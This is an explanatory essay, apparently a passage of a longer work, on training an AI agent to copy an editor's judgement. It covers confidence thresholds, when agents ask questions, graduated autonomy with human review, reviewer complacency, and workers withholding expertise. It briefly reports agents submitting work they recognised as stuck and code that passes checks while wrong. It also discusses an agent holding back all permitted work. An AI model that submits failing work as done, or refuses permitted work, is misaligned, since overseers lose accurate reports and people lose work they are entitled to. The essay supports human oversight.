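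When the second editor takes over, his agent could load the common file but not hers. To check whether her file would help him, the institute could have three agents judge thirty of his past reports. The first would have no files, the second would have the common file, and the third would have both files. If the third agent agrees with him less often than the second does, her personal rules are making the agent worse at matching his judgments.

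## When may the agent act without the person's review?

An agent that usually agrees with the editor still saves her little time if she has to read every note before it goes out. Researchers faced this problem in the early 1990s with much simpler programs. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, describe assistants for email and meetings that learned by watching one user. When a meeting invitation arrived, the calendar assistant looked up a few of the most similar past cases, predicted what the user would do, and calculated its confidence:

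confidence = (1 − (d_same / n_same) / (d_other / n_other)) × n / N

N is the number of cases the agent looked up, and n is how many were similar enough to count. Of those, n_same agree with the prediction and n_other don't (with a minimum of 1). The two *d* values are the distances to the nearest case of each kind. Suppose the editor's agent looks up five reports, all similar enough to count. The editor returned four, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and published one, at 0.4. The agent predicts a return with confidence (1 − 0.05/0.4) × 5/5, or about 0.88.

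The user sets two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. If the agent's confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action. If its confidence is also above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and lists the action in a report to the user. Maes and Kozierok suggest a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse, so the editor might let her agent file a report at 0.8 but email an author only at 0.95.

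In tests with simulated users, seven calendar assistants learned to make mostly correct predictions, and they had low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. But the confidence formula measures similarity to past cases, so a confidence of 0.88 doesn't mean the agent is right 88 per cent of the time. The user therefore has to choose the thresholds by checking how earlier predictions turned out.

### Acting, asking or waiting

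In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, based the thresholds on costs and benefits. His program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability, *p*, that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility. For acting, this is

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

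Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, with their own utilities.

Suppose the editor's agent has drafted a note that returns a report to its author. These are the invented costs, in minutes of her time:

| Option | She wants the report returned | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Send the note | 0 | 120 |
| Ask her | 3 | 3 |
| Leave the report in her queue | 20 | 0 |

A wrong note takes her two hours of apologies and rescheduling. If the agent leaves a faulty report in her queue, she spends 20 minutes finding the fault and writing the note herself. Answering the agent's question takes her three minutes. If *p* is the probability that the report is faulty, the expected time she loses, in minutes, is 120(1 − *p*) if the agent sends the note, 3 if it asks her and 20*p* if it leaves the report alone. The agent should therefore send the note if *p* is above 97.5 per cent, leave the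 report alone if *p* is below 15 per cent, and ask her in between.

If the note goes to a colleague down the corridor and a mistake would waste only ten minutes, the agent can send it when it is 70 per cent confident that the note is right. If the professional is absorbed in other work and a question would take 12 minutes of her time instead of 3, the original thresholds fall to 90 and 60 per cent, so the agent asks less often and sends more wrong notes. Saving the question for later would usually be better. LookOut used a model of how long users liked to spend reading a message before being offered help.

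The rule only works if *p* is accurate. If the agent estimates *p* at 98 per cent for notes that are right 90 per cent of the time, sending one loses an average of 12 minutes, four times as much as asking. The table also leaves out the time the author loses over a wrong note. If that is another 120 minutes, the threshold for sending rises to 98.75 per cent.

### Do current agents ask when they should?

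Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this at the company Scale AI. They took 300 software and database tasks and gave each one three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two instructions that contradicted each other. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question was about one of the gaps. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. These are the results for the database tasks:

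| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4 per cent when it had to ask. (The paper's text gives slightly different best scores, 38 and 12 per cent.) Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, so the drop doesn't show how often this problem arises in ordinary work, but it does show that the agents often guessed. In 45 per cent of one category of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

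Training can improve this. The researchers trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

Their main score weights asking about every gap and avoiding irrelevant questions equally. This would penalize irrelevant questions too heavily for the editor. Each question takes her three minutes and each mistake takes two hours, so she recovers the time spent on questions if one in forty prevents a wrong note.

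The timing of a clarification also affects how much it helps. The PricewaterhouseCoopers study *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supplied missing information at fixed points in 84 tasks. In one set of short tasks, agents succeeded 78 per cent of the time if they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50 per cent if they learned it three tenths of the way through, and 40 per cent if they never learned it. Information about which data to use helped less, but its value fell more slowly. Agents succeeded 46 per cent of the time if they received it a tenth of the way through, 36 per cent if they received it halfway through, and 33 per cent with no clarification.

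When agents could choose whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through a session and Claude halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal.

The editor's agent should therefore ask at the start whether a report is for the public or for a private briefing, but it can't ask everything then. In the Scale AI tests, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about only 11 per cent of the gaps in database tasks when it had just the task description, and 61 per cent when it could explore the data. The agent should probably skim the whole report before it asks.

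Both studies used simulated users who always knew the answer, and the information the agent lacked was usually a fact or an instruction. Neither tested whether an agent can tell when it is unsure how one person would judge something, such as whether she would accept the phrase "northern cities".

### Earning permission one skill at a time

Weber and Taneja would have the agent earn its independence separately for each skill. The editor might let it return short updates by itself while she still checks everything it drafts about legal threats. The Digital Apprentice has four tiers:

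| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe and form hypotheses | Authorises the next tier after a number of sessions |
| L0, sandbox | Write drafts that have no effect | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Prepare work for use | Approves each piece before it has an effect outside the system |
| L2, autonomous | Do the task alone, under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

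To move up from L0 or L1, the agent has to meet conditions based on its correction rate, ρ, which is the share of outputs that needed a correction. The system calculates this over successive windows, W, of equal size:

- **C1:** ρ(W_t) < ρ(W_(t−3)), so the rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **C2:** ρ(W_t) ≤ τ_corr, so the rate is at or below a fixed limit.
- **Q1:** a large enough share of the outputs reach a set quality score. This applies only if the system has a validated scorer.

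The full rule is

promote ⇔ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ (no scorer ∨ Q1) ∧ H_auth = 1

where H_auth is 1 if a person has explicitly authorised the promotion. Demotion doesn't need anyone's permission. It happens automatically if the correction rate exceeds another limit, or if the system is too uncertain because the work is unlike what it has seen before. The agent must then meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. This asymmetry makes sense, because an unnecessary demotion costs the editor some reviewing time, while an unjustified promotion could send wrong notes to authors.

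Weber and Taneja don't give values for the window size or either limit on the correction rate. An agent that needed no corrections three windows ago can't pass C1, because its rate can't fall below zero. A mediocre agent whose true correction rate stays at 10 per cent passes C1 by luck in about 39 per cent of checks if the windows contain 20 notes. If τ_corr is 5 per cent, it passes both C1 and C2 in about 27 per cent of checks, and only the editor's refusal, or a scorer if there is one, would then prevent its promotion. Dropping C1 and using larger windows would be better.

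### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the agent sends the editor 20 notes and she corrects none of them. If its true correction rate is *r*, the chance of this is (1 − *r*)^20. That chance is 5 per cent when *r* is 13.9 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the agent could still need correcting about one time in seven. To show that the rate is below *r*, she needs at least

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*)

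notes in a row without a correction. For a rate below 1 per cent, that is 299 notes. If she corrects one along the way, she needs 473.

With the costs in the earlier table, sending a note is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is below 2.5 per cent. It takes 119 notes without a correction to show that the agent's average error rate is that low. At 100 notes a month, the editor could collect them in five or six weeks. If she divides the work into five equal skills and tests each separately, she'll need about six months, and her standards may have changed by then.

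The calculation also assumes that future notes will resemble the ones she checked. If none of the 299 involved a company threatening to sue, they provide almost no evidence about how the agent would handle such a threat.

The biggest assumption is that she notices every fault. If she catches only half of them, a correction rate below 1 per cent means the fault rate is below about 2 per cent. To show that fewer than 2.5 per cent of notes are faulty, she would need 239 clean notes instead of 119.

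### When the reviewer stops checking

An editor could realistically catch only half the faults. Researchers call it automation complacency when people monitor a usually reliable system less carefully than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have other tasks competing for their attention. An editor would normally have such tasks, since the agent's purpose is to free her for other work.

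Newer studies have found similar problems with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that still passed the available checks. Participants easily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults while feeling highly confident. Some made only general checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. In interviews with 12 other people, one said they checked an AI system's work at first but became "mindless" once it seemed to be doing well.

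Experienced people take shortcuts too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The editor might similarly assume that a verdict is sound because the note mentions the appendix.

Asking the editor about the difficult cases won't necessarily solve this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions that a model answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. Showing people the model's top two answers helped them when the model was right. When it was wrong, seeing them made no meaningful difference, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. So when the agent asks the editor about a borderline report, it should show her the relevant passage and let her decide before showing its own verdict.

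The number of notes could also become a problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does, and that approving work without understanding it is meaningless. That is another reason not to count every note the editor leaves unchanged as a success.

The planted errors that Weber and Taneja recommend would show how closely she is checking. With her agreement, the institute could mix 20 faulty notes into the agent's usual work over a few months and make sure none can reach an author. If she catches ten, her catch rate is probably between 27 and 73 per cent. At a catch rate of 27 per cent, 299 notes without a correction would show only that the fault rate is below about 3.7 per cent. The planted faults need to be the kind that people miss, such as a plausible verdict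 based on the wrong table.

Someone also has to keep checking after the agent reaches the autonomous tier. If the editor steps in only for exceptions, she'll make few corrections, and the correction rate will look excellent even if the agent's work is poor. The system's other monitors may detect a decline, but they have the same weakness as any automatic judge. The editor could read a random 10 of every 100 notes. If a tenth of the agent's notes became faulty, those 10 would include at least one faulty note about 65 per cent of the time, so a serious decline could still go unnoticed for a month or two.

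### When her standard conflicts with duties to others

All the promotion conditions measure whether the agent satisfies the editor, or a scorer built around her method. An agent could meet them perfectly while copying something she shouldn't be doing. Suppose that:

- she always publishes appendices in full, and one contains a table from which readers could identify three patients, in breach of privacy law;
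- her profession's code requires every publication to name its funder, but she usually leaves funders out of short updates to save space;
- a charity that commissioned a report needs it for a hearing on Thursday, but by her usual standards the report should go back for a new title, which would take until Friday.

Weber and Taneja discuss duties to other people mainly in connection with recording them. They say an organisation must establish its legal basis for observing people, and what rights those people have, before the agent starts. They don't say what the agent should do if the expert's own standard is the problem.

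The agent has good reasons to defer to the professional. She may know that patients gave permission, or that the professional body has granted an exemption. The agent may misread the law, and many professional codes use words such as "fair" and "reasonable" that leave room for judgement. She also has to answer for the decision, and it is hard to justify holding her responsible if the agent can overrule her whenever it interprets a rule differently.

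But the patients never agreed to her standards, and her approval doesn't make a table lawful. Copying her can also make her lapses more frequent. If she leaves out the funder in 60 per cent of updates, an agent that always follows her more likely choice will leave it out every time.

Outside rules can reasonably stop the agent from acting, but the agent shouldn't use them to act against her. It would hold the hospital report, show her the table and the rule, and wait. If she has permission, she can record it. If she doesn't, the agent shouldn't publish the report, and the institute can require a lawyer's approval before anyone does. The agent also shouldn't write to the patients or a regulator based on its own reading of the law.

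The client's interest is usually something for her to weigh rather than a fixed limit, because clients sometimes want things she ought to refuse, such as a title that claims more than the data support. However, waiting can harm a client who has a deadline. If the agent holds the charity's report until she next checks her queue, the charity may miss the hearing. The agent should tell her about Thursday's deadline straight away and suggest options, such as correcting the title herself that afternoon.

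Adding other people's losses to the cost table works for a loss such as an author's wasted afternoon. A short list of things the agent may never do alone is safer when nobody at the institute has the right to accept the risk for the people affected, as with a breach of privacy. However large a loss the table assigns to a breach, an agent that is confident enough will go ahead, and confident agents can be wrong.

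Such a list also needs testing, because an agent could obey it by holding back everything. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs cases in which an agent should hold back with similar ones in which it should act. The institute could make two versions of the hospital report, one with the table that identifies patients and one with only regional totals. The agent should hold the first and process the second as usual.

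## What if the expert does not want to be copied?

All the methods so far need the editor's help, and she may not want to give it if she suspects that the institute will need her less once the agent has learned her job. She can hold back without openly refusing. In an interview, she can describe the routine cases and leave out the difficult ones. While the screen recorder is running, she can follow the official checklist and do her real checking on paper. She can leave faults in the agent's drafts. She can also change notes she thinks are fine, so that the correction rate stays too high for anyone to let the agent work alone.

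A test might not reveal that the expert is withholding her reasons. Suppose 180 of her 200 verdicts were routine, and she settled the 20 difficult ones by phone for reasons she keeps to herself. An agent that matches all the routine verdicts and half of the difficult ones scores 95 per cent, and the institute may not notice the problem until another company threatens to sue.

Employers have met this resistance before. In the early 20th century, Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches into American factories to write down what workers knew. O'Connor recalls that the workers then lost their say over how to do the job, and strikes broke out. She argues that employers can't train AI this way, because employees have to consent and actively help.

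That is truer of some work than others. La Nación's *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana* describes a Dutch company, Monumental AI, that interviewed bricklayers while developing a bricklaying robot. The bricklayers often gave answers no more helpful than "I've always done it like that". Hours of video then showed that they vibrate their hands slightly as they press a brick into the mortar, which strengthens the bond. A camera can record a movement like this whether or not the bricklayer wants to explain it, but very little of the editor's judgement is visible from outside.

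### How much workers hold back

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), economists at Harvard and MIT, studied how willing people are to share what they know. For *Labor as Capital*, they surveyed 1,039 full-time workers in the United States. In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80 per cent said they had some or a lot of knowledge that their employer's documents didn't contain. About 60 per cent had useful work information in private emails or chats, and a similar share had some in private AI prompts.

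The researchers showed each person one of two short videos about AI at work. Only one explained that companies can train AI systems on recordings of their employees. People who saw that video scored 35 per cent higher on an index of unwillingness to share, which covered reluctance to do things like document their work or accept more monitoring. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored channels, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

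People don't always do what they say they would, so the researchers also studied a job that all the participants really did, answering surveys for money. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that in a later version of the study, with 971 people, 41 per cent of those who saw the video about training turned down $10 for their past survey data, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The institute adds that workers believe they have substantial control over how much of their knowledge employers can see, but gives no figure for this. Most people still took the money, though selling old survey answers is much less risky than teaching an employer how to do your job.

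In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a decision closer to the editor's. They gave 61 professionals a simulated problem from their own line of work, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager. A language model turned each person's answers, reasoning and conversations into a draft skill, which the person could correct. The researchers then asked whether an organisation could reuse the material. Of the 31 people asked about use by other professionals, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked about use by AI systems.

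The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on seven refusals against one. Five people in the AI group raised the fear of being replaced, and one in the other group did. The participants had spent about an hour on an invented case, and an editor might be more protective of methods she has taken twenty years to develop.

The expert may not get the chance to refuse, because a former teammate could use a system like COLLEAGUE.SKILL to make a skill file from her old emails and chat messages without her involvement.

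### Meta's recording programme

Meta at first gave its employees no choice about being recorded. In April 2026 it began installing software on work computers in the United States to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take periodic screenshots. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, the program, called the Model Capability Initiative, covered a list of approved apps and websites, including Gmail and Google Chat. Meta said its AI agents needed real examples of how people use computers, such as choosing from a dropdown menu, and that it wouldn't use the data to evaluate anyone's performance.

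Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had the larger aim of building agents that would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them, according to a memo quoted in Geo News' *Meta deploys surveillance software to track employees' screen activity*. TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’* reports that Meta was also preparing to lay off about a tenth of its staff.

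The most popular comment under the internal announcement asked how to opt out. Bosworth replied that employees could not do so on a work laptop. More than 1,500 people signed a petition, and by early June Meta had told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the company would pause the whole programme for an unknown period. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended after protests and an internal leak that exposed collected data across the company. It is unclear whether this was still the June pause or a new decision.

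The half-hour pauses could have distorted the data. People are most likely to stop a recording when they are doing something delicate, so an agent trained on the rest would have fewer examples of how they handle such work. Meta could probably tolerate these gaps, because it wanted ordinary computer skills and had tens of thousands of people to learn them from. An institute that wants one editor's judgement can't fill the gaps in her recordings with somebody else's work.

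### Expertise capture

Ending a recording programme doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. People make an AI assistant useful by giving it examples, instructions and corrections. The judgement in these can stay in the assistant's files, logs or parameters, under the employer's control, after the person stops taking part. In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) call this expertise capture and consider it a deeper problem than surveillance.

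Ekelhart and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change that can happen to a contribution, each of which makes it harder to trace and remove. For the editor's change from "nationwide" to "in six cities", they might look like this:

| Change | What happens to her correction | Can the institute remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A log stores both titles | Yes, if it knows where all the copies are |
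| Interpretation | A model combines the edit with other people's to write a rule | It can delete the rule, but not easily her part of it |
| Training | The two titles help to adjust an adapter | Only by deleting the whole adapter or training it again without them |
| Passing on | A new model learns from the adapted agent's output | Deleting the original titles may make no difference |

A promise about one of these may not cover the others. If the institute deletes its logs after ninety days but trained a model on them in the second week, the model still has what it learned. Researchers are working on ways to make models unlearn particular examples, but these methods can damage the model's other abilities, and it is hard to check that they have worked.

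The institute therefore has good reason to train a separate adapter for each editor. It can delete an adapter that only she trained, but it can't remove her contribution from a shared one. Separate adapters may be somewhat less accurate, since the best model in the radiotherapy study also learned from the other physicians' patients.

### Whose knowledge is it?

The institute has a strong claim to the editor's recorded work. It pays for her time, provides the reports and the software, and has to answer to clients if confidential material gets out. Cullen and colleagues explain that American law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data from their work, and that employers own the copyright in what employees produce as part of their jobs. But lawmakers wrote the copyright rule for products such as reports and designs, when detailed records of how someone worked were rarely worth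 collecting.

Her own claim is to the know-how behind the work. In the past, an editor who changed jobs left her notes with her employer but took her judgement with her. She still takes it, but now the institute can also keep a working imitation of it, while she loses the assistant she spent years teaching. Ekelhart and colleagues don't think either side can simply claim to own the result, because she developed her judgement with the help of colleagues, clients and the employer's resources.

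Many workers seem to accept the employer's claim until they learn about the training. Among people who saw the video that didn't mention the training, only 14 per cent disagreed that paying someone's wages entitles an employer to recordings of how they work. The video that did mention it nearly doubled the share who strongly disagreed, from 5.8 to about 11 per cent.

European law gives workers some rights, but Ekelhart and colleagues find gaps in them. The right to take one's personal data elsewhere covers only data the person provided, not what a system inferred from it. So the editor might be able to get some of her messages, but not the rules a model derived from them. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as for records the law requires an employer to keep. The EU AI Act requires record-keeping only for high-risk systems, not for ordinary workplace assistants, and it doesn't require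 a record of which worker contributed what.

The editor can't consent on behalf of the other people in the recordings. A charity that shares its plans with her on a call hasn't agreed to let the recording be used to train an agent that will later work on a rival's report. In Song and colleagues' study, some people who were happy to share their finished work held back conversations because these contained private matters about employees.

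Ekelhart and colleagues suggest storing each memory in two linked parts, the lesson and the case it came from. For the problem with the hospital report, the lesson would be that when two counts of a sample disagree, the agent should find out which cases are missing. The hospitals' names would stay in the second part, under the institute's control. The researchers don't know whether a system can do this reliably, since removing the details sometimes removes the lesson too. The institute could also ask clients for permission before recording anything. Clients who refuse may well have the most sensitive cases, so the agent should leave their work to the editor.

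### Making it worth her while

Cullen and colleagues built an economic model of why an expert would hold back. Let θ be the value of her work for a year, α the value an agent could produce in her place, and γ her share of the difference she makes to the employer. Her pay next year is then

γ × (θ − α), or zero if α is larger than θ.

Suppose θ is 100 and γ is one half. Without an agent, the institute pays her 50. If she teaches it everything this year and it can produce 60 without her, her pay falls to 20. So she is better off teaching it nothing, unless the effort of hiding what she knows outweighs the 30 she would lose. The model assumes that the institute can't tell how much she is holding back, and that neither side can commit this year to next year's pay.

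Letting her sell her own data would not solve this if a second editor's records could train an equally good agent, although about 70 per cent of the people who were asked liked the idea. If she refuses to sell, the institute can use his records, and her pay still falls to 20. He is in the same position. If they bargain together, the institute has no agent unless both agree, so they can each keep their 50 and ask for a share of anything the agent adds. Cullen and colleagues therefore favour collective ownership, though their model ignores disagreements among the workers. One precedent is the 2023 contract that stops American film studios from training AI avatars on actors' recordings without consent.

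How well an expert can bargain alone depends on how easily other people's records could replace hers. An agent could learn why this editor is stricter about titles only from her own files. But most of the criteria in Wang and colleagues' study were shared, and an agent might learn standards like those nearly as well from a colleague's records.

A one-off bonus is the simplest way to pay her, but in the example it would have to make up for a loss of 30 every year. Business writer Faisal Hoque suggests sharing profits with experts and giving them a continuing job checking and updating the system. The second idea also suits the institute, because the agent's files will go out of date without her. Paying her for each correction would be a mistake, because it would reward unnecessary ones.

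Control seems to matter as well. Song and colleagues asked people what would make them more willing to share, on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much more willing. The group sharing with AI gave an average rating of 6.03 to being able to review, correct, restrict or withdraw their material, and 6.07 to being credited for its reuse. Both ratings were significantly higher than in the group sharing with people. But some participants preferred to stay anonymous, and the editor may not want her name on a note she has never read.

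Several participants wanted a guarantee that AI wouldn't replace them. An employer can break that promise when budgets change, so a right to withdraw her material may protect the editor better. To honor that right, the institute has to record where each item came from, how confidential it is and what anyone later made from it. Ekelhart and colleagues warn that these records are much harder to reconstruct afterwards.

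An expiry date would spare her from asking. For example, the institute could agree to stop using her personal file and adapter six months after she leaves, unless she renews the permission for a fee. The agreement would also have to forbid training other models on the agent's output, or her methods could remain in those models after the deletion. Without her corrections, the agent would gradually fall behind her standards anyway, which limits what the institute would lose. The institute could keep the common file of rules that all its editors accept, and she could take a copy of her own rules, with the clients' details removed, to her next job.
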